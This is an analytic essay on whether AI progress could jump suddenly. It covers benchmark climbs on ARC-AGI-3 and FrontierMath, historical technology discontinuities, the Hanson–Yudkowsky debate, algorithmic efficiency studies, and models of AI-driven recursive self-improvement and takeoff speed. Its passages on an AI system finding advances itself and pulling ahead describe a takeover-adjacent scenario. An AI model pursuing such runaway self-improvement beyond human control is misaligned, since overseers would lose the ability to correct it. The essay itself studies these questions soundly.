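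Developers don't have to wait for such skills to appear, because they choose the training data. In a 2025 experiment that Berti and colleagues describe, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them, and the change was sharp even when the team measured it by loss. So the share of the data matters as well as the number of examples. A laboratory that adds practice material for a neglected skill could therefore get a sudden gain with no extra compute, though the gain would usually be narrow because the material was chosen for that skill.

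### How rare the largest leaps are

Shah and colleagues surveyed the literature and concluded that leaps from random guessing to scores over 90 percent are rare. Each of the two examples they give came with about ten times more training compute.

A tenfold increase in inputs is large, and models trained at two or three sizes in between might well have had intermediate scores. The two examples still violate Shah and colleagues' condition on the size of sudden improvements. The survey is also less reassuring about a missing part than about individual tasks, because past progress on individual tasks is a poor guide to a change that would improve many of them at once.

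### From 0.5 to 63 percent in six months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen unexpectedly fast since the benchmark came out in March 2026. It tests AI systems on simple games without giving them the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37 percent. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, revised the best launch score to 0.50 percent in April.

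The middle column of the table below gives official scores. The second and third scores come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the next two from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The right-hand column shows an invented series of models on an S-shaped curve like the one Epoch AI uses, where each model is one unit more capable than the one before.

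| Model | Score | Invented steady series |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, March | 0.50% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's Fable-class models | about 20% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 50% |

The steady series rises almost as steeply as the real one, so the shape of the climb is not evidence of a jump. The real models were not evenly spaced in time or in inputs, so the shape doesn't rule out a jump either. Some single steps were large. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent about three months later.

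The scoring rule makes scores rise more steeply as models improve. On each level, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result, capped at 1. An AI that takes four times as many actions as the person gets about 6 percent for the level, one that takes twice as many gets 25 percent, and one that matches the person gets 100 percent.

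Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute or what data went into each model. Opus 5 was the first model in its line that Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Although one private test is weak evidence, these results would fit a gain from practice at a particular kind of puzzle, as in the experiment with invented biographies, better than a broad gain in reasoning.

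The software around the model, called a harness, made an even larger difference. In the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. In July, OpenAI ran it with two settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent, though the two runs may not be strictly comparable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with the new settings, when no leading model had previously solved more than the first.

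Of all the improvements, this one looks most like adding a missing part. The model could already reason well enough, but it kept losing its earlier reasoning, and fixing that took no training. Outside the test, abilities did not jump, because OpenAI's customers could already use both settings.

GPT-6 Astra's results in September varied in the same way. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes, Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. It scored 99.9 percent with a second harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies. But the setup may not have been exactly the same in July, so some of the rise from 30.2 to 62.7 percent could reflect a change in the test rather than a better model.

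### The last tier of FrontierMath

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5 percent. The record later reached 48 percent, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra then solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

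The last score is not directly comparable with the first two because it comes from a corrected version of the test. Epoch AI released that version, with 43 Tier 4 problems, in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Some errors could have made a correct solution count as wrong. If a fifth of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers, a perfect solver would have scored 80 percent, and a system that scored 48 percent would have solved 60 percent of the sound problems. The true share may be higher or lower, but part of the rise from 48 to 97.6 percent probably came from the corrections.

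Even without them, a rise from 5 percent to nearly all in fourteen months would be remarkable. But a test made up only of very hard problems is likely to go from almost entirely unsolved to almost entirely solved with fairly little progress, because the problems need similar skills and are similarly difficult. Over those fourteen months, developers also released several generations of models, with unpublished amounts of compute, new training data and more time to think about each problem. A rapid rise in all these inputs would produce a steep curve over time with no jump, as in the case of exploding inputs.

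Developers could check whether a large model's abilities appeared suddenly. They usually train smaller models first, and they know how much compute each one used. They could plot the smaller models' scores against compute, using a scoring rule that gives partial credit and repeating the cheaper runs from several random starting points, and then see whether the large model's score is close to the trend. If it scored far above the trend on many unrelated tasks, including some that nobody had trained it for, that would be good evidence of a jump in general ability.

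## How large single advances are

Until a laboratory runs that check on a system close to general intelligence, forecasters can base a starting estimate on the history of technology. If nearly all technologies improve in small steps, they need a special reason to expect a jump in AI, whereas a jump would be fairly ordinary if a few large advances usually account for most of the gain.

### Ten clear jumps in 38 trends

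Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions, many of them from personal contacts and from questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They then looked for measures with usable records, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015; last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas.

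AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. An invention that takes it to 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts counted anything over ten years as a jump and anything over a hundred as a large one. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value could not plausibly be a continuation of it.

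Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump, and 63 events caused the 88 jumps. For 48 of those events, the earlier trend was too unclear to show that anything remarkable had happened. Ten of the other 15 events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
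| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | the same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
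| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that the record didn't capture. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. But a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic. By the time one could, in 1919, planes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once.

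The missile was similar, except that people could have predicted the jump from the rising range and speed of rockets. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any plane. A jump in general ability might be just as predictable from some narrower measure, if researchers knew which one to watch.

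How common large jumps are depends on whether one counts by time or by progress. On average, the trends AI Impacts studied had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large robust jump, or 2 percent over twenty years. But such jumps made up about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend, so a given level of performance had roughly a 14 percent chance of being reached in one. Since general intelligence is a level of performance, 14 percent seems the better starting point, though it is probably too high because of how AI Impacts chose its trends.

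Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after the 1987 ceramic it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress.

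AI Impacts concluded that no argument it had seen gave good reason to think a large jump was more likely in AI than in technology generally. It called the general rate extremely low, but had verified only about five jumps when it wrote that. Grace, who worked on the full set, found jumps more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Her finding raises the estimated general rate but doesn't affect AI Impacts' judgement that AI is no more likely to jump than other technologies.

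### Is AI the same kind of thing?

The researchers picked trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The figures for a random sample of trends are unknown. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they followed some trends for only a short period.

The choice of measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The method of extrapolation can matter too. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend, but naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

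Jumps were much more common in measures that few people were trying to maximise. AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 per trend in everything else. That supports Christiano's view that large surprises come mostly from neglected areas. AI companies sell general usefulness, so this evidence suggests it will rise more smoothly than a score on an obscure test.

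Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. If a measure doubles every four months, as some of METR's time horizons have, ten years of progress amounts to thirty doublings, or a factor of about a billion. An overnight eightfold gain would be astonishing but would count as only one year of progress. AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess ratings and the image-recognition contest that a deep network won in 2012, and found no ten-year jump in either. These findings rule out very little, especially because the contest had only two years of earlier results.

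AI Impacts also measured progress against time rather than against the money and effort spent on it. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had ever spent on explosives research. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted to build a ship that size. Some of the ten jumps would be smaller if AI Impacts had adjusted the trends for such efforts.

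Studies of algorithms are more relevant to AI than studies of pyramids. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises a 2013 study by Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving over several decades. Better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve from year to year. But these programs were for narrow tasks, and Grace warned that people tend to study problems on which progress is fast.

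### Hanson's earthquakes

In 2018 Hanson wrote that a vast literature on innovation finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and that AI had so far fitted this pattern. He allowed for exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. He also expected rapid change once AI could replace most human workers, but thought this change would be spread across the world rather than concentrated in one team.

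In the original debate, Hanson guessed that insights follow something like a power law, with many of small scope and a few of large scope. That guess leaves open how much of the total value comes from the largest insights. If the number of insights worth more than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), the best 1 percent carry about 5 percent of the total value when *a* is 3 and about 46 percent when *a* is 1.2. Both cases have many small insights and few large ones, so the dispute is about the value of *a*, which nobody has measured for AI.

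AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without training on human games, revived the argument in 2017. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky wrote that reality had proved more extreme than his own side of the debate. He admitted that he had not predicted the earlier AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

Hanson replied that one unusually large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes generally are, and that the same is true of one large advance in AI. He added that two in a row would be stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 2 percent of AI advances are large if Hanson is right and 10 percent if he is wrong. In a hundred advances, the chance of at least one large advance is 87 percent if he is right and nearly 100 percent if he is wrong, so finding one multiplies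 the odds that he is wrong by only 1.15. The chance of two in a row is 3.8 percent if he is right and 60 percent if he is wrong, so finding two in a row multiplies those odds by about sixteen.

Some advances since 2017 may meet this standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes forecasts about AI, later commented that much of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay applied equally well to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple, standard network with a great deal of computing power had again beaten more specialised programs. This slightly overstates GPT-3's results, since it often lost to systems prepared for a particular task. GPT-3 also used the transformer, so GPT-3 and the transformer are not separate ideas. Reasoning models are another candidate, and one estimate is that they improved performance as much as using ten times the computing power for training would.

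There have therefore been perhaps three or four large advances since 2017, with many smaller ones in between. That is more than a single freak advance but not quite two in a row, and Hanson didn't define how large an advance had to be. None of them gave its inventor a lasting lead. Google published the transformer, and DeepSeek published a method similar to o1's within four months. These cases support Hanson on the question he cared about most, whether one team could leave the rest behind.

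Hanson also proposed a test using citation data. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same across many fields. If AI research depended unusually heavily on a few large advances, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected that they would not.

The citation test could fail if citations follow a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of the advance. One field's three best papers might be worth 1,000, 10 and 1, and another's 12, 11 and 10. If researchers simply cite the best paper most and the second best next, the two fields will show the same pattern of citations. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted to see evidence for it. People also tend to cite papers that others have already cited, which can concentrate citations on a few papers even where the advances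 are equal. Hanson also suggested comparing the values of patents. Nobody appears to have published the citation test or the patent test for the machine learning of the past decade.

### Where 22,000-fold efficiency came from

Researchers can measure lumpiness more directly by removing advances from an AI system and seeing how much worse it gets. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible.

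One study replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the network then needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the transformer itself, made the network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

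That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the curves gave an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, and at 2023 budgets even an early transformer came out 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

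A second change also mattered more at large scale. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. The remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

Because these gains multiply, researchers compare them by their logarithms, so a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold gain. On that basis, the move from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total, and adding Chinchilla scaling raises that to 88 percent. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that changes of design are rare, with long periods of small refinements between them. If the extrapolation is sound, this is quite strong evidence that AI progress is lumpy.

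The calculation extrapolates very far. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while leading models have many billions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls an earlier version of the calculation heroic because it extended the curves by about five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller than they measured. But they admit that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Their total is smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain by a factor of 6.5.

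### A large idea that pays out slowly

When gains grow with scale, the size of an advance depends on the scale at which it is tested. The transformer might have seemed a modest improvement to someone testing it on a small computer but a revolution to someone with a 2023 budget, though the design was much the same. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could do worse at small scale and better at large scale, in which case only the richest laboratories would be likely to discover its value.

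The same fact makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of a modern transformer appears to rise by about 63 percent a year as developers use more computing power, even if nobody changes the design. Measured against an older kind of transformer, it stays at a constant factor of two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual formula, which this finding undermines:

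*C* = *A* · *T*

Here *C* is capability, *T* is training compute, and *A* is the quality of the algorithms, which researchers infer from the part of capability that compute doesn't explain. If one old idea helps more as compute grows, *A* will rise every year, and the rise will look like a steady stream of new ideas.

A single large idea doesn't necessarily cause a jump in capabilities. Most of the transformer's benefit arrived over six years, as inputs grew. Progress can be smooth even if it depends on a few major ideas, when each one needs more computing power to deliver most of its benefit. Yudkowsky's view that few ideas matter could then be compatible with Shah and colleagues' view that capabilities grow smoothly. A new idea would cause a jump if its benefit was already large at the scale laboratories had reached when they found it.

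### Better data and hundreds of small changes

Gains in AI efficiency seem to come from more than new designs. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Epoch AI thinks much of the difference came from better training data, some of it written by other AI models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that three well-known estimates of about three- or fourfold a year agree only by accident, because they describe different things.

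In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the contributions of data and design by training small models with different combinations of text collections and model-building recipes. They used one public collection and one published recipe from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. They found little sign that a new recipe needed new data to work. Even so, the two improvements together raised efficiency only about 15-fold, a third of the product of the separate gains.

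This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Patel and Han's experiment covers the period after the large change to transformers, when the recipes improved by an average of 24 percent a year and the data by 51 percent. Hanson would expect modest gains like these. Data may also matter less for the largest models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text as well as good.

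People who build the models also often describe progress as many small improvements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred or so little things rather than a few big ones. A sceptic replied that the main difference was far more computing power, and that most of the little things were engineering to make the larger training run work.

Both descriptions can be true, because many small changes are valuable for what they make possible. Patel and Han argue that better recipes mainly helped by letting developers use more computing power at all. As networks grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and each problem needs its own repair. The transformer and these repairs are complements, since the transformer delivers its 352-fold gain only if hundreds of small repairs keep a giant training run going. Giving the transformer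 72 percent of the credit therefore doesn't show that the field could have managed without the small changes.

### How the 2008 predictions have fared

In 2023 one reader went through the roughly 700-page Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and scored the side predictions that later events could settle.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, Lenat's hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | no | yes | Yudkowsky |
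| Which comes first, AI or a computer copy of a human brain? | AI | the copy, by a little | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | no | yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system carry over to others? | rarely | yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need enormous computing power? | no, a desktop of 2008 might do | it matters a great deal | Hanson |
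| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | much less than Hanson thinks | yes | unclear, leaning to Hanson |
| How many insights are missing? | about ten, perhaps one or two | a great many, mostly small | unclear, leaning to Hanson |

The scorer thought Hanson had done a little better overall. The prediction about computing power counted most, because the breakthroughs from 2012 on depended on running fairly old methods on much faster chips.

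Commenters objected that the scoring was kind to Hanson. His admiration for Cyc suggests he expected intelligence to need separate engineering for many skills, and GPT-3 would have greatly surprised someone who believed that in 2008. Others thought developers mostly train new models from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, and that two language models can't simply pool what they know. One commenter guessed that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have helped more than sending back today's chips. Yudkowsky has said he argued in the debate that simple designs would generalise widely, but the scorer searched the text and couldn't find that argument stated clearly.

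The scorer also made at least one mistake. The review cited programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 as evidence that AI needs human knowledge, claiming that both had to start from human play. DeepMind's StarCraft program did, but OpenAI's Dota program started from random moves and learned by playing against itself.

Events since 2023 support parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. Hanson's case is stronger because developers now routinely train one model on another's output, which is a way of sharing what a system has learned, and because rivals have copied new methods within months. But reasoning models improved a great deal by practising on problems with checkable answers, without imitating human solutions, which favours Yudkowsky, though these models had first been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Epoch AI also notes a recent year in which capabilities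 improved without much growth in training compute, another point in his favour. Work by Gundlach and colleagues gives some support to his view of how many insights matter.

Yudkowsky now looks closer to the truth about how few ideas matter most and how simple they can be. Hanson looks closer about how much computing power and human knowledge those ideas need, and how quickly they spread. Neither man's overall view predicted that one simple design would do many kinds of work, but only after a company had spent a fortune on chips and trained it on much of what people have ever written. The scored predictions also leave out the main event they disagreed about, in which an AI system finds the next advances itself and pulls ahead within weeks or hours.

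## What changes when AI does the research

If AI systems take over AI research, they could solve many separate problems within months, even without a general method or a coincidence of timing. The table shows the ten-problem example with research on every problem sped up by the same factor.

| Speed of research | Average wait for all ten | Average gap before the last | Chance that all ten fall in the first year |
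|---|---|---|---|
| present speed | 59 years | 20 years | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 10 times | 6 years | 2 years | 1 in 11,000 |
| 100 times | 7 months | 10 weeks | 93% |

The solutions come in the same order as before, and each takes the same amount of research, so there is no jump, just as there is none when inputs explode.

Faster research would also speed up work on all ten problems at once, which makes 1 in 10 trillion a poor estimate of the chance that they are all solved in the same year. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance to research running a hundred times faster next year should give almost a 5 percent chance to all ten being solved that year.

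Some research takes a fixed time, however quickly the researchers think. Testing whether a system can learn a job over six months takes six months. If the tenth problem needs such a test, the last gap can't shrink to ten weeks.

### The growth equation

How much research would speed up depends on how strongly better AI helps researchers find still better AI. Most of the debate uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

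(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *A*^(−*β*) *I*^*λ*

The left side is the growth rate of *A*, which here means the efficiency of software. If *A* doubles, the same computer does twice as much useful work. The terms on the right are:

- *I*, the research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- *λ*, which describes how much extra effort helps at any one time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
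- *β*, which describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is 1, then once efficiency has doubled, the same effort produces half the growth rate.
- *θ*, a constant that sets the overall pace.

Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises with efficiency, so growth runs away when *λ*/*β*, the *returns to research*, exceeds one. At exactly one, growth is exponential, and below one, the growth rate falls.

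If *λ* is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, returns of 2 make each later doubling take 71 percent as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into three and a half years, though physical limits would end the process earlier. With returns of 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and the first ten take about 25 years.

But returns below one don't rule out a fast takeoff. If the switch to AI researchers also multiplies research effort by 100 on the first day, then with returns of 0.8, the ten doublings take three months instead of 25 years. Software becomes a thousand times as efficient in that time, even though growth slows throughout.

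### Estimates of the returns

The best data come from Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat. Its developers test every proposed change on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day and results by the program's rating from 2013 to 2024. They estimated *λ* at 0.39 and *β* at 0.48, which gives returns of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of one is only slightly more than a standard error away, so even with these data we can't tell whether returns in computer chess are above or below it.

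A cruder method divides the annual growth rate of efficiency (55 percent) by that of testing (23 percent). The result is 2.4, nearly three times the careful estimate. Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other fields.

| Field | Returns to research | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Learning from fewer trials (reinforcement learning) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
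| Solving logical constraints (SAT solvers) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Each row uses a single figure for how fast efficiency doubled and measures effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Erdil and colleagues warn that this measure can miss other inputs, including the growing computing power that researchers use for experiments. If that computing power contributed to the efficiency gains, the estimates are too high.

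Later estimates also fall on both sides of one. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggested about 1.2 for AI software, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) uses 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year. The same calculation would give 2.1 with Epoch AI's guess that efficiency rises tenfold a year.

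In the speed-up example, the chess estimate of *λ*, 0.39, means that a hundred times as much effort speeds up progress only sixfold, and a hundredfold speed-up would need about 130,000 times the effort. This loss occurs because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. AI researchers that each think faster should duplicate less than a larger number of slow ones.

### Steps that don't speed up

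The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim, and that nobody has given good enough evidence for it. One reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that a process with many steps is limited by its slowest step, that physical resources are finite, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

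The growth equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which *β* measures. The argument from linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Erdil and colleagues use a conversion from Stockfish's developers, in which each doubling of computing speed adds about 99 chess rating points. Ignoring draws, every 99 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating grows linearly. Nobody knows which scale better describes the output of an AI researcher.

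The objection that some steps in research stay slow is harder to answer. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argued in 2017 that science is already a self-improving system, because its discoveries produce better instruments and computers for the next scientists. Yet he judged that its progress had been roughly steady while the people and money going into it had grown exponentially. His explanation was that when one part of such a system improves, another part starts to hold the system back.

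In all of Chollet's examples, people did whatever the machines couldn't, and the number of trained people grew slowly. If AI could do every research task, the number of trained people would no longer limit research, but physical limits would remain, chiefly computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs.

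Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers' labour can replace that computing power. Economists call this the *elasticity of substitution*, which is near zero for strict complements and large for good substitutes. Suppose a laboratory gets a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips, and the two inputs have equal weight. Research speeds up about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2, only doubles if it is one half, and doesn't speed up at all if it is zero.

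In Whitfill and Wu's first model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes. In their second, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest systems, the elasticity of substitution between them was close to zero. There was too little data to tell which model is right, so the most important estimate for this objection could be at either extreme.

Optimists reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments and that more efficient software lets each chip run more of them. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models first, though this works badly for an idea like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which better algorithms help only up to the level that training compute can exploit. If compute is 100, improving algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but improving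 them further to 10,000 adds nothing without more data centres.

OpenAI may already have been short of chips in August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model that month for security reasons, and the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell 59 percent in a week. Experiments on other models used about 85 percent of the computing power this freed, so researchers evidently had other uses waiting. The figures don't show how valuable those uses were.

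Human judgement could also be the slow step. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models two effects of better AI separately: chips do more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The second effect can matter far more, because once the human tasks set the pace, extra copies of the AI add almost nothing, while cutting the human share from 10 percent to 1 percent lets research go ten times as fast. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

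### From 20 to 100 percent of tasks

Davidson's model combines these effects. It centers on *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20 percent of them. The length of the takeoff depends on the size of that gap and how fast developers cross it. They speed up as they go because AI takes over more of the research and attracts more money for chips.

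A much simpler version shows why most of the acceleration comes late. In the earlier case of steady inputs, AI goes from 20 to 100 percent of intellectual work in eight steps of two years each. If AI also does the same share of research tasks, in negligible time, while people do the rest at their old pace, research runs 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20 percent of the tasks, twice as fast at 50 percent and ten times as fast at 90 percent. If each step runs at the speed reached at its start, the eight steps take about 7 years instead of 16, with the first taking 19 months and the last ten weeks.

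Strong feedback also makes the number of remaining problems less important. Suppose effective compute starts by growing tenfold a year, and every tenfold increase doubles the pace of growth. Developers would then achieve a 10,000-fold increase in about 22 months. Someone who thinks general intelligence needs many more parts that are hard to develop might assume a 100-million-fold increase is necessary, but that would take only six weeks longer. Without the feedback, the two increases would take four and eight years.

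Davidson's model and these examples assume that AI takes over tasks a few at a time as inputs rise, so we can't use them to find out whether a missing part would cause a jump. They do show how quickly a takeoff could end without a jump.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no person in the loop). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above level 3, at which AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

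Anthropic rated itself using its own models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI judge AI-produced work.

The share of the work AI does also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26 percent took no time and people did the other 74 percent at their old pace, research would go 35 percent faster. AI also helps with most of the rest, so the gain could be larger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said AI had made research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was going twice as fast.

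Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a higher figure for individual researchers. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumed that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, though some of his colleagues disagree. If agents now write three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold rise is equivalent to a less than threefold rise in code written by people.

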